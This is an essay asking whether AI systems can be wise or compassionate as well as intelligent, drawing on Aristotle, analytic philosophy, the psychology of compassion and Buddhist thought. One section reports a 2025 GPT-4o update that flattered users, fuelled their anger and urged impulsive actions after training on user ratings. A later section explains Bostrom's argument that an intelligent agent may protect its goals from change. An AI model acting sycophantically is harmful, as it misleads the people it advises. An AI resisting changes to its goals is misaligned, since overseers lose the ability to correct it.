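# Intelligence, Wisdom and Compassion: Whether Machines Can Have More Than the First

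## What do intelligence, wisdom and compassion mean?

Wisdom is good judgement about what matters and about how to live and act. Philosophers in many traditions have ranked it above every other achievement of the mind, and many of them distinguish it from intelligence, the ability to solve problems and reach goals. Compassion means recognising another's suffering and being moved to relieve it, and it belongs in this discussion because many Buddhist schools tie it to wisdom. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have worked mainly on intelligence. Whether a machine could also be wise or compassionate has become a more pressing question as people ask systems such as ChatGPT about their marriages, illnesses and family quarrels, and often get answers that sound wise and compassionate.

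Intelligence, wisdom and compassion each have competing definitions. Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom, which he called phronesis, from cleverness. Buddhist writers use prajñā for a kind of understanding that translators usually call wisdom, and karuṇā for compassion. Psychologists have their own definitions, which they need for measurement. People who disagree about whether machines can have these qualities can still share a working definition of each, as long as its wording doesn't settle the question.

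### Intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit machines and animals as well as people. They looked for what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common and concluded that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." A later review, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), ranks this among the definitions closest to a consensus.

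Legg and Hutter leave the goal unspecified. One person may want good grades and another a place in a basketball team, and each is intelligent to the degree that they can get what they want in circumstances they could not fully foresee. The definition also doesn't list faculties that an intelligent thing must have. Reasoning, planning and memory matter only through their effects, and a machine might reach its goals using abilities that no human has. When Legg and Hutter turn the definition into mathematics, they use a reward signal to inform the agent of its goal, much as an experimenter guides an animal with food. The agent's score depends on how well it collects the reward, regardless of whether the reward is worth collecting.

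Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, used the word "intelligence" more broadly. He thought the fundamental faculty was judgement, or "good sense". Readers who share his usage will find it odd to separate wisdom from intelligence, but that disagreement is largely about words. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, there is still a substantive question of whether a greater ability to reach goals would by itself lead to a better choice of goals. Philosophers who believe intelligence and wisdom differ in kind think it would not, however great the ability became.

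### Wisdom

Philosophers who write about wisdom today agree at least that a wise person has a good grasp of how to live well, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026). Some take this grasp to be knowledge, others understanding, and others well-justified belief. Many start from the wise person's role as an adviser in difficult situations. Such an adviser needs more than the correct theory of well-being. Even if pleasure were the only thing good in itself, someone who knew only that would have little to offer a friend whose family was falling apart.

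Psychologists disagree about what wisdom consists of. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) compares several of their theories. The wise reasoning model consists entirely of ways of thinking, such as knowing the limits of one's knowledge, seeking out other people's viewpoints and allowing for change. The three-dimensional model adds sympathy and compassion for others. Balance theory requires using knowledge for the common good. So a machine that handled uncertainty and conflicting viewpoints very well might satisfy the wise reasoning model but not the three-dimensional one, and no experiment on the machine could show which model defines wisdom correctly.

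Johnson and colleagues explain wisdom by its function, arguing that people need it for problems they cannot settle by calculation. The values at stake may have no common scale, the decision may change what the person wants, or nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes. Rules of thumb and stories about how similar cases went help, but the rules conflict and sometimes fail. A wise person also monitors their own thinking and notices when a favourite rule does not fit. In the paper's example, a mother named Willa urges her children to put their relationship ahead of the money they are fighting over, but she would question that advice if one child were taking advantage of the other.

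In this report, wisdom means good judgement about what matters and how to live and act, including which goals to pursue. Accounts differ on whether it also requires virtue, long experience or feeling for others.

### Compassion, and what people confuse with it

In *Compassion*, a review of the psychological research, Goetz, Keltner and Simon-Thomas (2010) define compassion as the feeling that arises when one witnesses another's suffering and that leads to a desire to help. They argue that it is a distinct emotion, with different causes and bodily signs from sadness, love or distress. Other psychologists put less emphasis on the feeling. *Dimension‐Specific Attentional Sensitivity in Fears of Compassion* adopts psychologist Paul Gilbert's definition of compassion as a sensitivity to suffering, including one's own, with a commitment to try to relieve and prevent it. The paper also describes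 a Buddhist-influenced account of compassion as a way of relating to suffering that people cultivate through mindfulness and equanimity.

Whether a machine could have compassion depends largely on this choice. If compassion is a feeling, a system that feels nothing cannot have it, whatever it does. One could at least try to apply the terms "sensitivity" and "commitment" to something without feelings, although Gilbert's theory concerns motives that evolved in living creatures. The working definition (recognising another's suffering and being moved to relieve it) deliberately leaves the choice open, since "being moved" can be read either way.

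*Empathy and compassion* (2014) describes empathy as the capacity to share another person's feelings while knowing that the feelings are theirs. Sharing feelings without that knowledge is emotional contagion, which babies already show. People can empathise with joy, whereas compassion is a response to suffering. Sharing someone's pain may also leave an observer too distressed to help much. Psychologists use the terms perspective taking and cognitive empathy for the ability to work out what another person thinks or feels without sharing it, which people can also use to swindle others.

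Sympathy is much closer to compassion. Goetz and colleagues group the two in one family of emotions, partly because people who sort emotion words often place them together, and they treat compassion as the slightly broader term. Pity belongs to the family too, but it involves seeing the sufferer as an inferior. These distinctions do not hold across professions. In medical education, *The Jefferson Scale of Empathy* defines empathy as mainly understanding, but includes an intention to help, an intention that Goetz and colleagues would count towards compassion. When researchers report that a chatbot's answers are "empathic", the word may therefore refer to understanding, shared feeling or an offer of help, depending on which questionnaire they used.

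Politeness is the trait most easily mistaken for compassion in a machine, since most chatbots are polite nearly all the time. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017), in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, tested whether the two traits predict different behaviour in people. Their 340 participants filled in personality questionnaires and then played games for points. In one game, a player divided a sum with a partner who had no say. Players who described themselves as polite, meaning respectful and restrained, shared somewhat more (a correlation of 0.20). Compassion had a correlation of 0.13 with sharing, which fell to 0.03 once the researchers took politeness into account. In another game, which half of the participants played, a bystander learned how someone else had divided a sum and could give up points to compensate the person who had been given less.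 Compensation correlated more strongly with compassion (0.27) than with politeness (0.11). All of these correlations are weak, and the traits were self-reported. Still, the reversal is what one would expect if politeness and compassion were separate traits, and it is a reason not to treat politeness as evidence of compassion.

### How a language model learns to answer

ChatGPT and its competitors run on language models, which are programs with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings. Developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and an automatic procedure adjusts the settings to make the right continuation more likely. A model that gets good at this has learned how letters of condolence go, how advice columnists handle feuding relatives, and what monks and grandmothers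 tend to recommend. Developers then train it to respond helpfully to requests, partly by having people rate or compare its answers and adjusting the settings to make the better-rated kinds more common. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ordinary users as a training reward, according to its *expanding on sycophancy*. Human writing contains a great deal of wise advice, and people tend to give good ratings to answers that sound wise, so one should expect a model trained this way to sound wise whether or not it has any of the competence that good advisers have. It may have some, since that is perhaps the most reliable way to produce good advice in new cases, but sounding wise is not enough to show it.

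### The letter

Suppose a woman asks an AI to write a letter ending contact with her brother. He has borrowed money from her for years without paying it back, and last week he shouted at her in front of her children. She wants to send the letter tonight.

An intelligent answer is a letter that serves her stated goal extremely well. It is short and firm, leaves out the accusations he would want to dispute, and makes clear that she will not reply.

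Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when this is not warranted. A sycophantic answer praises her decision, whether or not it also includes a good letter. It tells her that she is brave and that her brother never deserved her, based on a few sentences from one side of a quarrel. Training on ratings can encourage this, since people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had this problem. By the company's own account, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including the new reward based on users' clicks.

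A wise answer checks whether the letter serves what she wants. She may never want to hear from her brother again, or she may want an apology and an end to his requests for money. In the second case she needs a different letter, and the one she asked for would be hard to take back. Her problem has features that Johnson and colleagues associate with the need for wisdom: loyalty to a brother and peace at home can't be measured on a common scale, and a year of silence may change what she wants. But a wise adviser need not steer her towards reconciliation, just as Willa would not keep defending the sibling bond while one child exploited the other. If the brother has been violent, or if she has been thinking about this for two years, the wise reply may be to write the letter without asking questions that make her justify herself again.

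A compassionate answer attends to the distress of both siblings. She is writing at the end of a humiliating week, and the model might acknowledge that and ask whether she has anyone to talk to tonight. Her brother is not in the conversation and will never rate the answer, but he will read the letter, which can be final without being cruel. A single reply could be intelligent, wise and compassionate. But kindness and good judgement can also conflict, for instance when a wish to spare the brother's feelings makes the letter so gentle that he reads it as an invitation to call.

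### What "approximate" can mean

Now suppose the model asks her the right question and then writes a firm and humane letter. Someone watching says that AI can approximate wisdom, or compassion. This could mean any of three things, and each needs very different support.

Someone who calls a model wise or compassionate may mean that competent judges would rate this reply, and others like it, that way. Supporting that claim requires some ratings and a reason to trust the judges. Knowing how the judges rate replies from people would also help. But the claim does not predict what the model will do next week with a different family.

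To claim that a model has this disposition is to claim that it has a stable tendency to judge and act in this way in new situations, even when doing so is penalized or goes unrewarded. The model would have to raise its question even when the woman is impatient and likely to click thumbs-down. It would have to show the same care when the brother is the one asking for a letter. A single lapse would not refute the claim, since wise people have lapses too, but regularly giving way under pressure would. Goetz and colleagues draw a similar distinction in people, between compassion as a brief emotion and compassion as a trait that persists across contexts and over time.

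The most demanding claim is that the model has wisdom or compassion in the full sense, meaning the disposition plus whatever understanding, motive or feeling it requires. Anyone who makes this claim has to pick an account of wisdom or compassion and defend it. On Goetz and colleagues' definition of compassion, this means saying that the model feels something. Accounts of wisdom differ more in what they require, as a dispute described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb imagines a man so depressed that he has lost all desire to live well, but who still knows how to and gives excellent advice. Whitcomb would call him wise. Others reply that he is merely knowledgeable, because a wise person is committed to living well. If Whitcomb is right, lacking that desire would not by itself stop a machine from being wise. His critics would require the machine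 to be committed to living well, and it is far from obvious what living well would be for a language model.

The full claim includes the claim about disposition, but support for a weaker claim is not support for a stronger one. If judges prefer the model's letter to one by a family counsellor, that supports a claim about output but doesn't show how the model behaves when nobody is judging. An objection may also count against only some of the claims. If a critic is right that the machine feels nothing, that is a strong case against its having compassion in Goetz and colleagues' sense, but not against the quality of the letter.

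## Why do philosophers say wisdom is more than intelligence?

An AI that writes the woman a perfect farewell letter to her brother has served her goal, but the goal may be a mistake. The classic discussion of the difference between achieving a goal and choosing a good one is in the sixth book of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BC). Aristotle compares several kinds of intellectual excellence there, and philosophers who think wisdom is more than intelligence still borrow his distinctions.

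### Aristotle's distinctions

Aristotle defines cleverness as the ability to do whatever leads to a goal one has set oneself. He thinks nobody can have practical wisdom (phronesis) without being clever, and that cleverness deserves praise when the goal is noble. When the goal is bad, it is only what W. D. Ross's translation calls "mere smartness". Aristotle describes a bad man who calculates well, gets what he set out to get, and so gets himself "a great evil". Aristotle doesn't count this as good deliberation, because deliberating well is supposed to lead to something good.

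Technical skill, which Ross translates as "art", is a reasoned ability to make things, such as houses. It is narrower than practical wisdom, which concerns the good life in general. A builder who makes a wall crooked on purpose, perhaps to show an apprentice what to avoid, is a better builder than one who does it by accident. With practical wisdom, however, Aristotle thinks a person who does wrong knowingly is worse than one who does it by accident. So a person can misuse a skill and still have it, which is not true of practical wisdom.

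Theoretical wisdom (sophia) is a grasp of the most fundamental principles and what follows from them. Aristotle mentions the early philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras, who knew things that were "remarkable, admirable, difficult, and divine, but useless", and who could not see what was to their own advantage. He still ranks theoretical wisdom above practical wisdom, because he thinks human beings are not the best things in the universe. But theoretical wisdom deals with things that could not be otherwise, and people don't deliberate about such things.

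Practical wisdom concerns matters that could go more than one way and that someone has to decide. A person who has it deliberates well about what makes for a good life. Aristotle's example is the statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general. Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particular facts as well as general ones. Someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will be less able to help a sick person than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome.

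Aristotle argues that nobody can be practically wise without being good, because practical reasoning starts from a premise about what is best, and calculation does not supply this premise. What seems best to someone depends on what they have come to enjoy and fear. Pleasure and pain distort judgements about what to do, though not judgements about the angles of a triangle. A vicious person therefore starts from a wrong premise, and greater skill makes him better at pursuing bad ends. Aristotle also thinks nobody can be fully good without being practically wise. He compares a child's natural kindness or courage, without reason to guide it, to a strong body that cannot see and so falls heavily. The argument need not be circular if people develop goodness and practical wisdom together.

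Aristotle writes in one passage that virtue makes us aim at the right target and practical wisdom finds the means, which would make wisdom little more than cleverness in a good person. But in another he describes practical wisdom as a true grasp of the end. The passages fit together better if finding the means includes working out what would count as achieving the end in a particular case. The woman with the letter may rightly want to protect her children and still have to decide whether protecting them means depriving them of an uncle.

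Aristotle also observes that young people can become good mathematicians but do not seem to have practical wisdom. A bright boy can master the abstractions of mathematics, but practical wisdom requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes years to gain. Aristotle adds that on subjects that depend on experience, the young "merely use the proper language" without conviction. He has noticed that people can say the right things about life without the understanding that usually accompanies them. This is a weaker argument than the one from character for a difference in kind between wisdom and intelligence, because the young mathematician lacks experience, which time might supply.

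### Knowing what one does not know

Socrates is the standard example of a wise person who claimed to know very little. In Plato's *Apology*, the oracle at Delphi declares that nobody is wiser than Socrates. This puzzles him, so he questions Athens' politicians, poets and craftsmen, who all claim to know more than they do. The craftsmen come off best because they do know their crafts, but they also claim to know about matters far outside them. Socrates is wiser than these people in that he does not think he knows what he doesn't.

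The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom* draws several definitions of wisdom from the story and gives a counterexample to each. If being wise were just believing that one is not wise, many foolish people with a low opinion of themselves would qualify. If it were claiming to know only what one does know, a cautious person who knew hardly anything, and nothing important, would qualify. Whitcomb (2011), in *Wisdom*, adds that vast knowledge would not make this person wise if it were all trivial, such as the exact distance between every two grains of sand on earth. He also doubts that wisdom requires humility about one's knowledge, because a being with godlike knowledge would have almost no ignorance to admit and might still be wise.

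So humility cannot be the whole of wisdom, but it is probably part of wisdom for people, who are never in the position of Whitcomb's godlike being. The newer entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds broad agreement across traditions, including in the Confucian *Analects* and the *Daodejing*, that humility is part of wisdom. The craftsmen also show that ability in one field does not prevent overconfidence in another.

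### Knowing how to live

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Robert Nozick's long list of what it takes to know how to live well. A brilliant chemist might know nothing on this list. A wise person knows which goals matter most, what is worth giving up for them, when they have enough of something, what their real motives are, and which limitations they will have to accept.

Nozick defined wisdom as the understanding one needs to live well. Whitcomb points out that several different sets of beliefs would probably be enough, in which case nobody needs any particular one of them. Read literally, the definition would then imply that nobody could be wise. A looser wording avoids that problem. A person who fully understands how to live well but is wildly reckless is a more troublesome counterexample, because many philosophers would refuse to call such a person wise.

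In *Wisdom*, Grimm (2014) divides knowing how to live into three kinds of knowledge: what is good or important for well-being, where one stands in relation to it, and a strategy for getting it. He shows why the second kind matters with a man called Smith, who rightly believes that a loving marriage is important but wrongly believes that he has one. Smith has the right priorities, but he is still a fool because he doesn't see that his selfishness has been wearing the marriage down for years.

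Grimm holds that wisdom requires knowledge, and one cannot know what is false. The philosopher Sharon Ryan objects that this requirement would mean Socrates, Confucius and nearly everyone else who died long ago were not wise, since so many of their beliefs were false. Grimm can partly answer this objection, because his three conditions concern well-being, and an ancient sage could be right about well-being but wrong about the planets. But the sages disagreed about what makes a life good. Where they did, at most one of them had knowledge, and it seems harsh to call the rest unwise if they thought carefully and had good reasons.

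### Living by what one knows

One way to exclude the reckless person is to require that wise people live by what they know. Sharon Ryan once held that a wise person knows how to live well and does live well as a result. Whitcomb replies that someone's wise choices might all end in tragedy through bad luck. He also imagines a sage whom others force into heroin addiction, and argues that the addiction does not destroy the sage's wisdom, although on Aristotle's view it would. He uses the depressed adviser to make a similar point. In one version, the man's depression is a side effect of medicine that saves his life, and Whitcomb thinks the doctor would have no reason to list loss of wisdom among the risks.

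Sharon Ryan later replaced the requirement of success with one of commitment, so that an unlucky sage could still count as wise. On her "deep rationality" theory, wise people have well-justified beliefs about how to live and about a wide range of academic subjects, hold few unjustified beliefs, and are committed to living rationally. Shane Ryan, another philosopher, doubts the academic requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks there could have been wise people in the distant past who knew very little physics or chemistry.

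Whitcomb's boldest counterexample is Mephistopheles, the devil who buys Faust's soul. Mephistopheles knows which advice will ruin Faust's life, so presumably he also knows which advice would make it go well. Whitcomb concludes that he is wise and evil. But knowing how to ruin a life may not require knowing how to make it go well, just as a saboteur may know how to wreck an engine without being able to build one. Whitcomb also thinks wise but evil figures must be rare, because knowing how to live well and deliberately living badly would be about as strange as knowing how to walk and deliberately walking badly.

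### Wisdom as an expert skill

In *Wisdom as an Expert Skill*, Swartwood compares the wise person with an experienced firefighter. Both have to make decisions in complicated situations with little time, and then carry them out. He argues that understanding how to act in such a field is an ability to tell, reliably and not by luck, which features of a situation call for which response. The expert also knows how to overcome fear or tiredness when it would get in the way. In one of Swartwood's examples, a friend lies to a wise woman named Tamika. She recognises that honesty between them is what matters here and that she should confront the friend gently but plainly.

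One counterexample is a person who handles her own life very well by trained instinct but cannot tell anyone else how to handle theirs. She seems to have the skill, but people generally expect the wise to give good advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a worry about how anyone would acquire such a skill, since experts need feedback. A firefighter soon learns whether the fire went out, but a woman who cuts off her brother may never find out whether she was right.

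### The argument from ends

These accounts disagree about a good deal, but on all of them a person could be extremely good at getting what they want and still not be wise. The main argument for a difference in kind builds on this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals, whatever the goals are. An agent may have any amount of it and devote it to bad or pointless goals.
2. Wisdom includes good judgement about which goals to pursue. An agent that devotes itself to bad or pointless goals does not have it.
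3. So an agent could have any amount of intelligence and still lack wisdom.
4. If an agent could have any amount of one quality and still lack another, then having the other is not just a matter of having a lot of the first.
5. So wisdom is not just a large amount of intelligence.

Whitcomb similarly argues that someone who can get whatever they want, but has no idea what to get, does not know how to live well. He adds that knowing what to aim at is not enough either if one has no idea how to achieve it. Like Aristotle, he thinks wisdom requires some ability to find the means to one's ends. This is compatible with the argument from ends, which denies only that such ability is sufficient for wisdom.

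### The orthogonality thesis

The claim that intelligence can serve any goal resembles Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, presented in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a highly capable AI could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

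Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He distinguishes it from rationality with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning.

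The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not imply that intelligent machines will have strange goals or that nobody can predict their goals. A machine might pursue the goal its designers gave it, and one copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. Bostrom also notes that the thesis does not mean that it is easy to give a machine the goals we want it to have.

The orthogonality thesis also does not directly imply anything about what an intelligent agent knows. The sand-counting AI might understand grief, marriage and friendship better than any human adviser, yet use that knowledge only when it needs people's help with the counting. Whitcomb does not require a wise person to care about living well, so he might have to call this AI wise. On his view, the argument from ends would instead need the premise that an agent could have any level of intelligence and still not know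 what is worth pursuing. That premise may well be true, but the orthogonality thesis does not establish it.

### Can one reason about ends?

An obvious objection is that people reason about what to want, and intelligence helps them do it. Many of the things they call ends are really means, and someone who notices that money is not bringing the security they hoped for has reasoned their way to a better goal. People also learn what things are worth. Grimm imagines someone who thought losing their job would be one of the worst things that could happen, then loses it and finds that they can struggle through. An intelligent person might need fewer such lessons, or might learn them from other people's lives.

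Final goals are a harder case. Parfit's man could follow every argument against his indifference to Tuesdays and give none of them any weight. Anyone who replies that a truly intelligent person would see how arbitrary the preference is must be using "intelligence" in something like Binet's broader sense, which already includes good judgement.

Bostrom gives a reason to expect that greater intelligence would often leave an agent's final goals unchanged. An agent is less likely to achieve what it now wants if it later stops wanting it, so it has a reason to protect its goals from change. An agent whose final goals include becoming compassionate would be an exception. People often let their values drift, and Bostrom suggests this may be because they do not know exactly what their values are. Reflection can therefore change what they want. How far reasoning improves an agent's goals seems to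 depend on whether the agent is open to changing them, and a highly intelligent agent need not be.

### If wisdom comes in degrees

The skill model might seem to weaken the argument in another way, because skills come in degrees. Grimm distinguishes the fully wise, who may not exist, from people who are on the way to wisdom and can be further along than they were five years ago. Swartwood likewise separates perfect wisdom from the kind real people can hope for. If there is no sharp line between the wise and the unwise, perhaps there is none between the clever and the wise.

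Even if intelligence and wisdom both come in degrees, it doesn't follow that enough intelligence amounts to wisdom, just as no amount of height adds up to a weight. The skill model of wisdom also covers ends. In Swartwood's account, wisdom concerns how to live "period", as opposed to how to live given some goal, and the wise person's skill turns the right general commitments into the right conduct. Firefighting is different, because a firefighter seldom has to ask whether the fire should go out. Cheng-hung Tsai, who defends a skill theory and has also written about artificial wisdom, concedes that having a practical skill does not require deliberating about what the skill is for.

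The skill model does show that much of a wise person's competence can be learned. Tamika had to read the situation and decide which of her commitments mattered most. People get better at this with practice, and intelligent people may improve faster. But a con artist also reads situations well, and practice alone does not improve what he wants.

### If understanding brings good motives

Some philosophers think that nobody can really understand that an act is wrong and be completely unmoved by it. This view is a form of moral internalism, and some ancient philosophers held related views. According to Aristotle, Socrates thought the virtues were forms of knowledge. Some Stoics thought that a fool becomes wise the moment he fully recognises that only virtue is good. If these views are right, and if enough intelligence brings such understanding, then a supremely intelligent agent could not be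 wholly indifferent to the good. The first premise of the argument from ends would then be open to doubt.

Bostrom has two main answers. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motive its moral understanding gave it. Or it might reason perfectly about means but lack whatever faculty it takes to understand moral facts fully. An internalist can fairly ask what that faculty is, since it would be odd if a machine that surpassed humans in every science could not grasp why cruelty is wrong.

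Aristotle thought Socrates was half right. He agreed that the virtues involve practical wisdom but denied that they are just knowledge. A person needs decent desires before they can see clearly what is good, so someone with bad enough desires never reaches the understanding that would move them. On that view, internalism could be true and intelligence would still not be enough. Whitcomb's examples of the addict and the depressed adviser count somewhat against internalism, since both seem to understand how to live but don't act on it. An internalist can reply that the addict is drawn to the better life but the craving is stronger. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, and the argument from ends is only as secure as the claim that great intelligence can exist without good motives.

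### "Does not guarantee" and "cannot produce"

If the argument survives all of these objections, it shows that intelligence does not guarantee wisdom. People sometimes take it to show that intelligence cannot produce wisdom, which is a much stronger claim. The ability to read is not knowledge of history and does not guarantee it, but people learn history by reading. Similarly, one of Aristotle's young mathematicians might be wise at sixty largely because her intelligence helped her see why a friendship failed or notice that she no longer wanted what she was working for.

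To rule this out, a philosopher would have to show that wisdom depends on something an intelligent agent could not acquire by using its intelligence, however much experience and good advice it had. The obvious candidate is good character, but Aristotle thought that people acquire it largely by practising good actions, and clever people can do that as well as anyone else if they have some reason to start.

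## How does Buddhism distinguish wisdom from intelligence?

Buddhist philosophers, like Aristotle, think people become wise largely through practice, but they mean a different practice and expect different results. Aristotle's wise person lives a good human life, whereas in most Buddhist schools wisdom frees a person from suffering by removing its causes, chiefly craving, hatred and a mistaken idea of what one is. The Sanskrit term for this wisdom is prajñā (paññā in Pali, the language of the Theravāda scriptures). Some translators prefer "understanding" or "discernment", and the choice matters because Buddhists disagreed about how much of ordinary thinking the word covers.

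### Three people and a heap of coins

Around the fifth century the monk Buddhaghosa compiled the *Visuddhimagga* ("The Path of Purification"), which is still a standard manual in the Theravāda, the main Buddhist school of Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia. In its fourteenth chapter he imagines a small child, a villager and a money-changer looking at a heap of coins. The child sees only that the coins are round or square and have patterns on them. The villager also knows that people value coins and can use them, but he can't tell a genuine coin from a false one. The money-changer can tell them apart by looking at a coin, striking it to hear its sound, smelling it, tasting it and weighing it in his hand, and he even knows which town or master it came from.

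The child stands for perception, which registers that something is blue or yellow. The villager stands for consciousness (viññāṇa), which registers the colour and grasps that the thing is impermanent, unsatisfactory and not-self. The money-changer stands for understanding (paññā), which does both and also brings about the path to liberation.

Buddhists identify impermanence, unsatisfactoriness and not-self as the three marks of ordinary experience. According to 84000, a project that translates the Tibetan Buddhist canon, the eighth-century commentator Vīryaśrīdatta explained that whatever causes and conditions produce is impermanent, whatever leads to mental defilement is suffering, and nothing has a permanent and independent self. A person who sees this clearly loses the attraction, aversion and confusion that depended on not seeing it.

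Buddhaghosa holds that consciousness can notice the three marks but can't bring about the path, however hard a person tries. That requires understanding. One way to make sense of this is that people can know things without being changed by them. The woman who wants to cut off her brother may know that her anger will have faded by spring and still write as if it would last for ever. If she had understanding in Buddhaghosa's sense, this knowledge would weaken the anger's influence on her.

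The simile fits a difference in kind, though it might seem to make wisdom a matter of degree because the money-changer knows everything the villager knows and more. A villager could become a money-changer, but he would have to learn to test coins, which he would not do by looking at more of them in the way he already does. The simile leaves open whether his existing abilities would help him learn.

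Buddhaghosa also thinks that understanding never occurs without perception and consciousness, though they often occur without it. When all three are present, they have the same object and nobody can separate them, which is why he calls the difference "subtle and hard to see". A vending machine can reject false coins, and a language model can classify experiences as impermanent, but on this analysis neither has any understanding unless it is conscious.

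### What one hears, works out and develops

Buddhaghosa divides understanding into three kinds according to how a person acquires it. People learn one kind by hearing it from others, reason out another for themselves, and develop the third by meditating until the mind reaches absorption, a state of steady and complete attention. According to the scripture he quotes, the reasoning may happen in the course of a trade, a craft or a science, as long as it leads to something true and relevant, such as that people own the consequences of their deeds or that feelings do not last.

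Training on text most resembles hearing, since Buddhist monks once learned most of their doctrine by listening to others recite it. Some developers now train chatbots on the scriptures. The Digital Orientalist's *Buddhism and AI* (2026) describes BuddhaBot-Plus, which draws its commentary on the Buddha's teachings directly from its training texts and may reach lay people in Bhutan and abroad by 2027. The article also mentions Roshibot, a chatbot that the Zen priest Jiryu Mark Rutschman-Byler made as an experiment in teaching.

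Buddhaghosa's category covers the understanding that hearing produces, and a listener can hear a great deal without gaining any, as a parrot in a monastery does. Unlike the parrot, a model can rephrase a teaching, apply it to a new case and answer objections. If understanding a teaching means being able to do these things, then models have some understanding. If it also requires consciousness, as Buddhaghosa thought, their performance doesn't show whether they understand.

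Models may also do something like reasoning things out. Developers train them to work through problems step by step and reward them for correct answers, which can lead them to conclusions that nobody had written down. Learning all its concepts from other people's writing need not disqualify a model, since a monk who reasons about impermanence also learned the word from someone. A stronger objection is that the rewards mostly go to answers that someone can check, as in mathematics and programming, and it is much harder to check whether a person has reasoned well about what to stop wanting.

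Meditation has the weakest counterpart in a model's training. Training with rewards changes a model through repetition, as practice changes a meditator, but Buddhaghosa describes more than repetition. He compares understanding to a growing tree. Teachings about what experience consists of are the soil, virtue and concentration are the roots, and five stages of growing insight are the trunk. A student should develop virtue and concentration before studying the teachings and asking questions about them. A developer might say that training a model to behave well is a little like training in virtue, but it is hard to name anything in a model's training that corresponds to concentration, which Buddhaghosa regards as the immediate condition for understanding.

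In his fourth-century *Abhidharmakosa*, the philosopher Vasubandhu says that "Abhidharma", the name of a body of systematic Buddhist philosophy, strictly speaking means pure prajñā, or wisdom. The texts share the name because they help people develop prajñā. A model that learns from these texts is therefore learning from aids to wisdom, as a novice does at the start.

### Relying on jñāna rather than vijñāna

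Indian Buddhists had four rules for studying scripture. Students were to rely on the teaching rather than the teacher, the meaning rather than the wording, texts with a definite meaning rather than texts that need interpretation, and jñāna rather than vijñāna. Vijñāna is the Sanskrit form of viññāṇa, the ordinary consciousness that the villager stands for, while jñāna here means wisdom or direct knowledge. Both words, like prajñā, come from a root meaning "to know", so the last rule ranks one way of knowing above another.

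The *Bodhisattvabhūmi*, a manual for bodhisattvas (people who aim to become Buddhas in order to free others), explains the rule in terms of how one comes to know. A bodhisattva should rely on knowledge that comes from meditation and not be content with the consciousness (vijñāna) of a teaching that comes from hearing it and thinking about it. Students still need to hear and think about teachings, since the other three rules are about how to do this well. But someone who does both well and stops there still has only vijñāna.

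According to an early treatise quoted in Dhammajoti's *Sarvāstivāda Abhidharma* (2015), anything that exists can be an object of both consciousness and knowledge. The treatise divides consciousness by sense, so that visual consciousness has visible things as its objects and auditory consciousness has sounds. It divides knowledge mainly by the Buddha's four noble truths, into knowledge of suffering, its origin, its end and the way to end it. A person can be conscious of a headache and also know it as an instance of something that craving makes worse.

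Some scriptures of the Mahāyāna, the movement that came to predominate in East Asia and Tibet, teach that reasoning cannot reach the highest object of wisdom. In the second chapter of the *Saṃdhinirmocana*, also translated by 84000, a bodhisattva questions the Buddha about an ultimate reality "beyond speculation". If such a reality exists, better reasoning would not bring anyone to it. This claim is much stronger than the one in the coin simile, and outsiders can hardly assess it. Meditators in other traditions have reported knowing quite different ultimate truths with the same confidence. Buddhist scholars were aware of this problem. Study Buddhism's *The Discriminating Mental Factor, the Opponent of Ignorance in Vaibhashika* explains that the commentator Sthiramati thought people could meditate deeply on a distorted idea and come away with a mistaken conviction, and that he gave members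 of rival schools as examples.

### Whether prajñā can be mistaken

Sthiramati called those mistaken convictions prajñā, which many Theravāda scholars would find very odd. The usage goes back to the Sarvāstivāda, a school that took shape around the second century BCE. In the encyclopedia article *Sarvāstivāda Abhidharma*, Dhammajoti (2020) ranks the school among the most important of its period.

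The Sarvāstivādins analysed the mind into separate factors and held that ten of them are present in every moment of it. Vasubandhu's list of the ten includes feeling, attention, concentration, intention (cetanā, which gives an act its moral significance) and, under another name, prajñā. In this system prajñā is the factor that tells things apart. According to Study Buddhism, it is at work when someone notices that a body is tall or short, fat or thin. It removes doubt, because a person who has distinguished something feels certain about it.

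The certainty that comes with prajñā may be misplaced. Sthiramati thought that prajñā is right when it rests on trustworthy scripture, sound inference or direct perception, and wrong when it rests on unreliable authorities or bad arguments. He classed innate understanding and knowledge of everyday conventions as neither. Someone convinced that they have a permanent self is therefore using prajñā, but using it badly. Dhammajoti confirms that for the Sarvāstivādins prajñā could be skilful or unskilful, right or false, and contrasts them with the Theravāda on this point.

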